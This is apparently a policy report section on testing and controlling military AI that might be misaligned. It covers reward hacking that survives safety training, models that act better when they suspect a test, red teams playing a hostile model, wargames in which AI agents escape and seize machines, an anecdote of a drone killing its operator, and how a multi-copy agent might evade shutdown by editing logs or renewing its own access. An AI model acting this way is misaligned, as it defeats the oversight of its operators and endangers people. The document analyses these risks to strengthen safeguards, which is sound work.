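Retraining the drone and repeating the failed test also would not show whether its goal had been corrected. CNAS describes Anthropic research on models that had learned to game their rewards. After standard safety training, the models appeared aligned on prompts similar to the training prompts but remained misaligned on other tasks. The drone might likewise pass every test with an allied radar and still have the wrong goal.

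### Models that recognize a test

Testers can vary the radar, the weather and the target, but every trial is still a test. This makes little difference for the drone, which cannot recognize a test, but it matters for language models, which can often infer from a task's contents that someone may be evaluating them.

CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models recognize tests, but they show how much the rate can change from one version to the next. CNAS adds that expanding reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to improve their models, seems to make models much more aware that they might be under evaluation.

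Some evidence also suggests that this awareness affects behavior. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing evaluations, the model became more likely to misbehave. The scenarios were artificial, and CNAS notes that misbehavior has so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use. But the result means that a model may behave well in tests partly because it believes it is being tested.

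A model's ability to recognize tests could have a large effect on their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognizes 10 percent of tests, 1,000 runs will produce about 45 incidents. A new version with the same tendencies that recognizes 80 percent will produce about 10, although it would behave no better in service. Real models will not divide their behavior so neatly, but testers would still need to estimate how often each version recognizes their tests before they could compare the two.

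Military tests may be especially easy for a model to recognize as tests if they involve invented units, tidy files and a network with no history. CNAS wants the government to build more realistic test environments, like the cyber ranges where hackers and defenders train. It also found only limited research on whether a military setting makes models more or less likely to misbehave.

Testers can get further evidence from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes includes a stated intent to deceive someone or get around an instruction. CNAS warns that if the Pentagon rejected every model that produced such statements, developers might train models to leave them out without changing what the models do. Testers would then lose one of their better sources of information.

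### A red team that plays the model

CNAS recommends that national security agencies use red teams to test whether their safeguards would detect and contain a model working against its operators. Agencies would assume the model is misaligned, so they would not need to find out first whether it is. The red team would have the same access as the model, such as the ability to read and send email or open code repositories, and would look for ways to cause harm that the safeguards miss.

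A model cannot invalidate this test by behaving well, because people play its part. At the imaginary air base, for example, suppose a red team controlled only the model's outputs and tried to get a launch past the two interlocks. The team would have a strong reason to notice that both interlocks relied on the model's own position estimate. Engineers could then fix that dependence even if the model had never shifted an estimate.

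The exercise tests the safeguards and provides no evidence about the model's actual goals. People may also play the part badly, because they work more slowly than software and may overlook methods that a capable model would find or try things that it never would. Another AI model could do some of the work, but CNAS considers this reliable only if the second model is about as capable as the first and sufficiently independent of it.

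In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne of the U.S. Air Force and Bailey of the National Intelligence University propose making alignment one of five criteria that an AI system must meet before the military fields it. A loitering munition, for example, would have to respect no-strike zones and cease-fires. Testers would put the system through many scenarios, and it would fail if it ever took a forbidden action. The proposal is not policy. Its red team would test the system rather than play the system's role, so the results would be less reliable for any model that could recognize the scenarios as tests, although Browne and Bailey are mainly concerned with narrower systems.

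The department's red-team instruction, both guidebooks and the SABER solicitation predate CNAS's recommendation of March 24, 2026, so they cannot show whether any defense body has since adopted it. On March 2, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported a new manual on cyber testing during development, which also predates the recommendation. Adopting the recommendation would not require a new kind of organization, because the cyber red teams could do much of the work if someone with authority over a network gave them an AI agent's account and told them to start from there.

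### The assessment framework in section 1533

Congress has given the department an opportunity to make such exercises routine. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, and the department must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step.

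| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with the framework |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. It must also require documentation of how developers built a model, which could help testers judge what the model might have learned. The section does not mention misalignment, but the team can add any element it considers appropriate.

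The framework must also let the department rely on assessments by other agencies. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the government, to include alignment in its work. If the center did, the department could use the results without building all the expertise itself.

The requirement to assess "major" systems covers only those that at least 500 people in the department use each year and that affect a sufficiently important information system. It might therefore exclude an armed drone with a few dozen trained operators, though it could easily cover an office assistant with thousands of users. The team's guidelines for evaluating future models do not have this threshold, so they could still cover the drone.

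A neighboring provision, Section 1512, focuses on security. It requires a policy on risks to the department's AI that include counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorized access and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In these examples, the danger comes from a person or a supplier rather than from what the model learned.

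### A smaller test office

Applying the new framework will also take staff, and the Pentagon has been shrinking its independent test office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half, arguing that it performed "redundant, nonessential" functions and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a June 2025 USNI News headline that put the office's budget cut at 80 percent. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

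The 2025 cuts streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and those on a faster acquisition track, either of which could well include an experimental AI weapon.

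Congress has protected some of the red teams. Under section 1507 of the 2026 act, the secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests, the Congressional Research Service notes. The Senate committee's 2027 defense bill would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association.

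## Wargames

A red team can show whether safeguards would contain a misaligned system, but not what commanders would do if they lost control of one during a fight. Militaries study such decisions in wargames, in which people play the leaders or staffs of opposing sides and face the results of their choices. Governments have long used these games to help them buy weapons, plan campaigns and set foreign policy. If a military's own AI systems always obey in the games, planners may not notice how much a plan depends on that obedience.

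### Who decides what happens

A typical game has a Blue team, which plays the home side and perhaps its allies, and a Red team, which plays the enemy. A third group, control, writes the scenario and tells each team only what it would plausibly know. Between turns, control can introduce events known as injects, such as a storm, a leaked document or a failed radio link. The teams choose their moves, and umpires work out the results with dice, probability tables, a computer model or their own judgment.

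Suppose the control team tells Blue that one of its drones has left its assigned area. Someone then has to decide where the drone goes next. If Red has hacked it, the Red team can decide. If a part has broken, control can roll a die or read out a scripted result. If the drone has learned to fly toward the strongest radar signal, control could move it by that rule. But a capable AI agent might respond to whatever Blue did to stop it, so a script would soon fail to cover its actions and somebody would have to play the agent.

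Games use AI in four different ways, and the choice largely determines whether a friendly system can turn on its own side.

| Part the AI plays | Who chooses its actions | Can a friendly system defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Player or adviser | An AI model, or people imitating one | Only if the rules allow it an objective different from its team's |
| Tool of the enemy | The Red team | No |
| Friendly system that fails | Control, by script or by chance | It can do harm, but it does not adapt to Blue's response |
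| Independent opponent | Control, or a team assigned to play the AI | Yes, if the AI starts out on Blue's side |

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, gives a detailed account of a game with AI as an independent opponent. It describes four runs of the scenario, Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The game belongs to a series called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person.

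Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as cabinet-level officials on the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator acted as the national security advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between runs. The third had one official among its 12 players, while all 11 players in the fourth came from government. Several military officers took part, but most of the serving officials were civilians.

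In the first turn, set in late 2025 or early 2026, a huge cyberattack strikes computer-controlled systems, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but cannot tell who is responsible, and the players must advise the president without that information.

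Players spent much of the turn trying to determine who was responsible for the attack, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI agent that had escaped control, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. A government that had first mobilized against China would find it very hard to ask for that help later.

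Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be infected, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Fear of another attack pushed them toward more aggressive measures.

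A week later in the game, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives. In all four runs, players now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and some way to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They were unsure how to carry out a counterattack, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

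Players also wanted the government to prepare for such a crisis by developing ways to capture and study a copy of the AI, trace its origin or owner, and determine whether the attack was an accident. They wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent and a better understanding of its possible motives. In two runs, they discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

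Smith and colleagues highlighted the need for rapid attribution, quick analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed response plan written in advance. Players said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built what it would need to carry one out. The game provides useful evidence about what informed people felt they lacked, but not about how likely the scenario is, because RAND chose the cause in order to study loss of control.

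The players treated the AI agents much as planners treat an enemy. They tried to infer the agents' aims, expected further attacks and looked for ways to strike back. Friendly machines turned on their own side only because the agents had captured them, which is a form of compromise even though no human enemy was behind it. The scenario did not identify the agents' original owner, so players never had to consider whether the Department of Defense had built them.

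The exercise also simulated the National Security Council rather than a military staff losing control of its own weapons. A staff in that position would have to decide whether to ground every aircraft running the same model, what to tell neighboring units, and how to keep fighting without the aircraft. The players weighed the economic damage from shutting systems down, but they did not have to decide whether to give up a weapon that troops needed that day.

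### Other Day After scenarios

RAND's other published scenarios in this series come no closer to depicting a misaligned military system. In a second *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which China begins a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Both countries want the AI, which does nothing of its own accord. Loss of control came up only in the players' arguments. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it, while those more worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's.

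Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran the wargame Viral Uplift ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, people misuse AI to design biological weapons. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The AI is a tool throughout, and no side's AI can turn against its own side.

RAND's European branch and two partners used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional model, FlowGPT, that the players' own government had funded and promoted. Criminals use it for large-scale cyberattacks. Although the model comes from the players' own side, the harm comes from criminals misusing it, so it does not defect either.

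The European players nevertheless ran into two problems that would also arise with a misaligned military system. They could not reliably assess the model's risks and depended on its developer's account. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting their own failure and damaging a company they had backed. A defense ministry that had spent years promoting a weapon could find it just as hard to suspend its use.

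### A misfire that control wrote into the script

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame run by researchers at Stanford in which a friendly AI weapon failed. In the game, 214 national security experts formed 48 teams, each playing senior officials advising the president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, small Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, and the Navy has a new AI system that links the ships' defenses, distinguishes friend from foe and can fire by itself.

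The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time and told others 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well trained the crew was. The teams recommended rules for using the system, but the president deployed it regardless of their advice. Three days later, a destroyer linked to the system fired on the boats and killed many of the people aboard. The teams learned that the weapon had not performed as intended and had to plan what to do next.

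Neither the system's stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the experts' choices, although China's behavior did. The less accurate system would make at least three times as many errors as the more accurate one, so the experts perhaps should have treated it differently. But with only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The form for the second move listed responses such as diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and various kinds of military action, but not suspending the weapon or investigating why it had fired. Teams could write those steps into a free-text plan, though nothing prompted them to. The omission made sense in a study of how crises escalate, where the misfire served only to start the crisis. The weapon could not fully defect, because it fired once, as scripted, and played no further part. A team that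 left it switched on would not have found out whether it would fire again.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an earlier RAND study of autonomous weapons and escalation, describes a wargame between China and the United States, Japan and their partners, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. According to a move-by-move account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institution, China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade a Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

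RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. An AI adviser with the wrong objective might well give an order as strange as the one-ship blockade, but in the published account every system kept serving the side that deployed it. RAND also suggested that planners could learn about failures in more advanced systems by studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets. The Patriot shootdowns are an obvious case to study.

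*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes another RAND experiment that year, in which Blue and Red fought with remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. The researchers adapted the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game. Vehicles in a game like this are playing pieces, so they can act against their own side only if a designer writes a rule for that.

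### AI as a player

AI models can now play teams in wargames. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defense attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes five turns covering about a day of a crisis that began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The designers gave the model a list of Russian priorities, weights for the institutions that shape Russian decisions and a penalty for escalation.

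ChatGPT put steady pressure on the alliance without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, stopped Arctic oil exports and staged video that made Norway look like the aggressor. Experts on Russia recognized the tactics but found the player too rational. For example, it never made a nuclear threat, probably in part because of the penalty for escalation.

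No friendly system could defect in this game, because the only AI played the enemy. But the evaluators had some trouble telling what the AI player was trying to achieve. Its explanations tended to describe what a move accomplished instead of why the model had chosen it, and one proposal, for an Arctic environmental conference, did not seem to serve any Russian goal. Wolfe recommends that the gamemaster always know the model's objective.

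The same arrangement could simulate a misaligned friendly agent whose objective is known to control but not to Blue. One difficulty is that a model may not play its assigned role. When Lamparth and colleagues had older versions of ChatGPT simulate their expert teams, describing every player as a strict pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put AI models on both sides, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash leading rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to King's College London, where Payne teaches. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had seen only the games without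 a deadline would have badly underestimated how often it used them under a deadline.

Payne also built failures on a player's own side into the rules. The computer occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a miscommunication, an unauthorized act or a technical fault. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Even a chance of about 6 percent per move would produce that figure in games of average length.

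GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war after choosing a lesser action, once a final warning and once a wider but still limited nuclear campaign. These were malfunctions rather than defections, because the accidents happened at random, served no goal and did not become harder to prevent when a player took precautions. The models deceived the rival state but not the one they were leading.

How much of the escalation comes from the models is unclear. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a small set of games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, with AI players on both sides of a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear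 weapons. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives drive escalation more than the models' dispositions do, but acknowledge that a few runs cannot settle the question. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

If League and Dawson are right, their third game somewhat resembles misalignment. Red pursued the objective it was given, which did not account for losses that a government would refuse to accept. However, no friendly system defected in the usual sense, because Red had no human commander in the game whose wishes it could disregard.

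Some studies test models as advisers, asking for a single recommendation instead of having them play a whole game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for one model to 23 percent for another. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixed nine rounds of a crisis in advance and let models choose only the tenth move. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

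An adviser in either study could only answer, so it could give bad advice but could not defect. The answers also don't show whether a model is misaligned, because that would require knowing what its developers or users wanted it to recommend, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers. Agreement between runs was low, so a staff that consults a model once can't assume the reply is its settled judgment. The models in all of these studies are older than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

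Leaders could also lose control without any system turning on them. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's strategic moves in a few informal experiments. Mazarr concluded that if AI models made strategy at machine speed, national leaders might become helpless observers, even if each model worked for its own country.

### The drone that attacked its operator

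The best-known story of a friendly AI weapon turning on its own side comes from a conference talk, not a wargame. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying enemy air-defense missiles. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission to fire. Because the refusals cost it points, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the refusals.

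The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the drone was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment but that the outcome was plausible.

The episode is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but it does show that an officer responsible for testing military AI had thought about a friendly weapon working around its operator. The drone in the story also makes a second move, which the scripted misfire near Taiwan and Payne's random accidents lack. After the trainers penalize it for killing the operator, it finds another way to stop the operator's orders, which the penalty doesn't cover. A wargame could reproduce this if someone played the drone and tried to keep earning points under each new rule.

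### What published games leave out

Published games are a small and unrepresentative sample. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, a page about the group behind the Day After exercises, states that the group has run hundreds of simulations, while the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift cover 20 runs in total. RAND also started the Robot Insurgency project and paid for it from its own income and donations, so the choice of subject reflects RAND's concerns and not necessarily the Pentagon's.

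Classified games can draw on real war plans and on data about how particular weapons fail. A military that had played through the loss of control of its own drones would have good reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy could learn from them which failures to provoke. The lack of a published game in which a military's own system defects is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has played one. The published games show that such a game would be practical, since officials accepted an independent AI opponent as a premise and worked through it in two hours.

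Secrecy may also limit the use of AI players in classified games. League and Dawson point out that classified scenarios are hard to run on AI companies' servers. A laboratory can run models on its own computers instead, but it may then lack the newest ones, which could be the models that decision-makers consult.

Designers may have practical reasons to leave out failures of friendly systems even when nothing is secret. Most games exist to test a plan against an enemy, and if Blue's drones attack Blue in the second turn, the sponsor learns little about the plan. Games with human players are expensive, so designers can seldom afford to run one both with and without the failure. Umpires would have no record of misaligned systems to base rulings on, and players who lose because of an invented failure may dismiss the result as unfair. The sponsor may be the service buying the weapon, in which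 case a designer could have trouble getting approval for a scenario where the weapon attacks its owners.

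## Stopping a friendly system that no longer obeys

Drone crews plan on every flight for a failure of their own aircraft, a type of failure that wargame designers may leave out. A remotely flown aircraft depends on a radio or satellite link that weather, terrain, jamming or faulty equipment can interrupt. Militaries therefore program the aircraft in advance with what to do if commands stop arriving. They also have procedures for regaining control and, if that fails, for ending the flight. These measures are probably the closest thing to a public plan for losing control of a friendly system, although planners designed them for broken links and not for a system that pursues the wrong objective.

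### When the link drops

The link carries commands from the operator to the aircraft, and video and instrument readings back. Because many interruptions are short, the aircraft may wait before reacting to one. Under one existing procedure, a timer runs for a minute before the aircraft turns around and either flies back to base by a preset route or circles at a holding point, which gives the crew time to reconnect.

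Crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, call the preset route the "emergency mission". The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires them to plan it before takeoff, check its status at least once an hour, and update it for weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace. On the way home, pilots delete waypoints as the aircraft passes them. At low altitude they must keep the aircraft at least one nautical mile from high ground, and when maneuvering they must also leave room for the turn it would make if it lost its link.

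Meanwhile, the crew tries to restore the link. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an attempt on September 4, 2017. About a minute after a new crew took over an MQ-1B Predator, a smaller armed drone, they lost its video and could no longer command it. They worked through the checklists and asked radar units and a nearby fighter to search around its last known position and along its emergency route, but nobody could identify it with certainty. The Predator never returned, and nearly a year later investigators had not found the wreckage or an explanation.

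In another Predator accident, the crew misjudged which instructions the aircraft was following. The U.S. Air Force found that a software anomaly had frozen one console, so the crew switched to a second. The aircraft began receiving commands again, but about five seconds later the crew stopped receiving its data. They assumed that the link had failed in both directions and that the drone was flying its emergency mission. But it was still receiving commands from the second console, where the throttle was at idle. The accident caused about $4.2 million in damage. An aircraft that stops sending data may be following its fallback program, an old command or neither, and the crew needs other evidence to tell which.

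### Ending a flight on a test range

Experimental drones are more likely to malfunction, so test ranges can require a flight termination system, which is onboard equipment that can end the flight in a controlled way, for instance by cutting the engine, even if the drone doesn't respond to commands. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), an advisory standard for American ranges, recommends an "independent and highly reliable" system where a range needs one to keep a vehicle inside its assigned airspace. Under the standard, a range that can't confine the danger to unpopulated areas should keep expected casualties below one per million flight hours.

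The standard also tells ranges to prepare for "undirected flight", in which a vehicle keeps flying under power but does not respond to its operator. The definition does not depend on why the vehicle stopped responding, so it would cover a misaligned drone that ignored its operator, even if the drone were flying purposefully. *System Considerations*, a Navy training text, is stricter about the fallback program and requires every unmanned aircraft to have an automatic way to recover after losing its link. It notes that an aircraft without redundant systems may also need a termination system that a person can trigger.

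The range commander accepts the risk of a test, and the Range Commanders Council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019) gives the commander final authority over operations on the range. Safety monitors can stop a test if it exceeds its limits. The 2018 standard does not specify who sends the termination command. For commercial space launches, the Code of Federal Regulations (as of February 2026) has "a flight safety official" initiate termination. Giving the decision to a safety official makes sense for drones too, because a test director who wants the vehicle back has a reason to wait.

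Ranges are also supposed to check that they can track the vehicle with their own instruments. A safety official with a separate radar and a separate termination receiver would not depend on the vehicle's own position estimate, whereas the interlocks at the imaginary air base do.

This protection mostly applies to tests, since the standard is not intended for vehicles already certified as airworthy. A military might also have good reason to leave a termination receiver off a combat drone, because an enemy who learned the code could bring the drone down.

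### The Reaper that flew toward Tajikistan

On September 13, 2009, the U.S. Air Force lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, where it had no test-range equipment to end the flight. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), released that day, reported that the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace when a crewed Air Force aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area. There were no reports of civilian injuries.

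The following July, WikiLeaks released military records from the war that gave more detail. Chivers, Gall and colleagues, in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, reported for The New York Times that the Reaper had lost its satellite link and that its pilot had tried repeatedly to regain control. As a last resort, commanders ordered an F-15E fighter to shoot it down before it reached Tajikistan. The jet came from Bagram Airfield, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area, and the fighter's missile destroyed the drone's engine. The satellite link then came back, too late to save the aircraft, so controllers steered it into a mountainside.

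Frank Hartnett, a spokesman for U.S. Air Forces Central, said in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that the order came only after "exhausting all options to establish positive control", and that the drone's track toward the border called for decisive action. These accounts make the reason fairly clear, but they don't give the name, rank or headquarters of the "commanders" who gave the order.

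They also don't explain why the drone was heading for another country, when a Reaper that loses its link is supposed to fly its emergency mission. Harwood reported soon afterward, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, that the Air Force did not know how or why operators had lost control. Commanders did not need to know the cause before acting, because an armed drone about to cross a border was a problem in any case.

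### A helicopter near Washington and two boats off California

The Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 3,000 pounds, also failed to follow its fallback program. FlightGlobal reported that controllers lost contact with one on August 2, 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. It should have returned to the airfield at once. "That did not happen as planned," a Navy spokesman said, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

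Instead it flew 23 miles north and northwest into restricted airspace around the capital, according to a Navy captain's statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). It was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators moved to another ground control station and regained control from there. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and The Register reported that the anomaly had combined with a user's action. The Navy then placed operating restrictions on the Fire Scout, which was sensible because other Fire Scouts could have had the same software fault.

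Two accidents with Navy drone boats in 2025 endangered people and vessels nearby. Jeans reported for Reuters that one boat stalled during a July test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat struck the first and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, another autonomous vessel had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and rescuers recovered its captain from the water.

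A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. Nothing in the reporting suggests that either boat was pursuing a wrong objective. But the towing accident shows that retrieving a misaligned vehicle could be dangerous, because a recovery crew may have to approach it before they know it is off.

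### Hostile acts by a friendly machine

Rules of engagement tell troops when they may use force. The unclassified part of America's standing rules, from 2005, allows self-defense against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against U.S. forces or certain others. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent force. Commanders add rules for particular wars and keep most of them secret. Reports from Afghanistan in 2009 often cited "ROE Card A", which Chivers and colleagues describe as covering self-defense. In one report, troops wrote that the enemy had posed "an imminent threat."

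A friendly drone that fired on its own troops would commit a hostile act on a literal reading, because the definition depends on the force used and its target. Troops could also attribute hostile intent to it, because they can't observe intent directly and infer it from conduct, such as an aircraft's course and speed. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado fired in self-defense at what they took for a missile. A missile has no intent, although the crew presumably assumed that an enemy had launched it. The radar-seeking drone, armed and flying straight at an allied radar, could look just as threatening to the radar's crew.

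The crew might hold fire anyway, since the drone's transponder would correctly identify it as friendly. Militaries sought more reliable identification after 2003, but that would also protect a misaligned drone until someone with authority told the crew to ignore its transponder. Past friendly-fire incidents offer little guidance because the shooters usually did not know what they were shooting at, as when an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

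The Reaper does not fit either term well. It was not attacking anyone, and officials said they shot it down because they had lost control of it and it was nearing the border. The commanders probably did not need to rely on self-defense rules, since armed forces can destroy their own property, as they do with equipment they cannot recover. They still had to consider the risk to people on the ground, which may be why controllers chose an unpopulated area.

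Troops under attack by a friendly machine could therefore defend themselves without waiting for an explanation of its behavior. If it had not attacked, the decision to stop it would most naturally fall to a commander with authority over the machine or the airspace, though no rule assigning that decision appears in the published accounts of the Reaper. In 2009, the commander had time to send a fighter after it. With the radar-seeking drone, a commander might have only minutes to act, and might also have to consult the drone's owner if it belonged to an ally.

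### Many copies on a shared network

All of these procedures depend on the vehicle being one physical object. Controllers could search for the Predator along a route, and a single missile was enough to bring down the Reaper. Crews also expect a vehicle to follow its fallback program, but the Fire Scout did not. None of these vehicles resisted attempts to regain control. The Fire Scout accepted commands from a second ground station, and controllers flew the Reaper into a mountain once its link returned.

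The radar-seeking drone might never start its lost-link sequence. Its link works and its instruments show a healthy aircraft, so no timer runs. An operator whose recall order had failed could deliberately cut the link to trigger the return route. That should work if ordinary autopilot code flies the route and overrides the learned model. If the model also flies the return route, a strong radar nearby might draw the drone off course again.

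One rule in the Reaper manual would suit a misaligned aircraft better. Crews must abort the mission after any uncommanded flight control input, even if the aircraft seems to work normally afterward. But aborting means bringing the aircraft home, which crews can do only if it still obeys.

An AI agent running in many copies on a military network would be harder to stop, though most of the steps have an equivalent.

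| Step for a drone | Equivalent for an agent | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the lost link | Notice that the agent is ignoring instructions or misreporting its work | Less reliably, because the connection may look normal |
| Start the preset return | Let the agent's access expire unless a person renews it | Yes, if computers outside the agent's control enforce the limit |
| Reconnect from another station | Send commands through a separate administrator account | Partly, because the commands may not reach every copy |
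| Search the last position and route | Search activity logs for every machine running a copy | Only if the logs are complete and the agent could not edit them |
| Terminate or shoot down | Stop the programs, cancel their passwords and isolate servers | For known copies, but other users may lose service |

Expiring access is the most useful of these because it does not require anyone to find the agent. It works like a fallback program and a termination system combined, since a copy loses its ability to act when nobody renews its access. It would be much less useful if the agent could renew its own access or create new accounts.

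A stop command also has to be more reliable when more copies are running. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and the command works on each one 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. About ten copies will keep running, and the chance of stopping all of them is roughly 1 in 23,000. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, the command could fail on only about one copy in 100,000. Stopping 990 copies may achieve little if a surviving copy can start new ones.

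Isolating whole servers would catch copies of the system that nobody had listed. It would also cut off people who depend on those servers, and someone would then have to restore service across the network. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game faced a similar choice.

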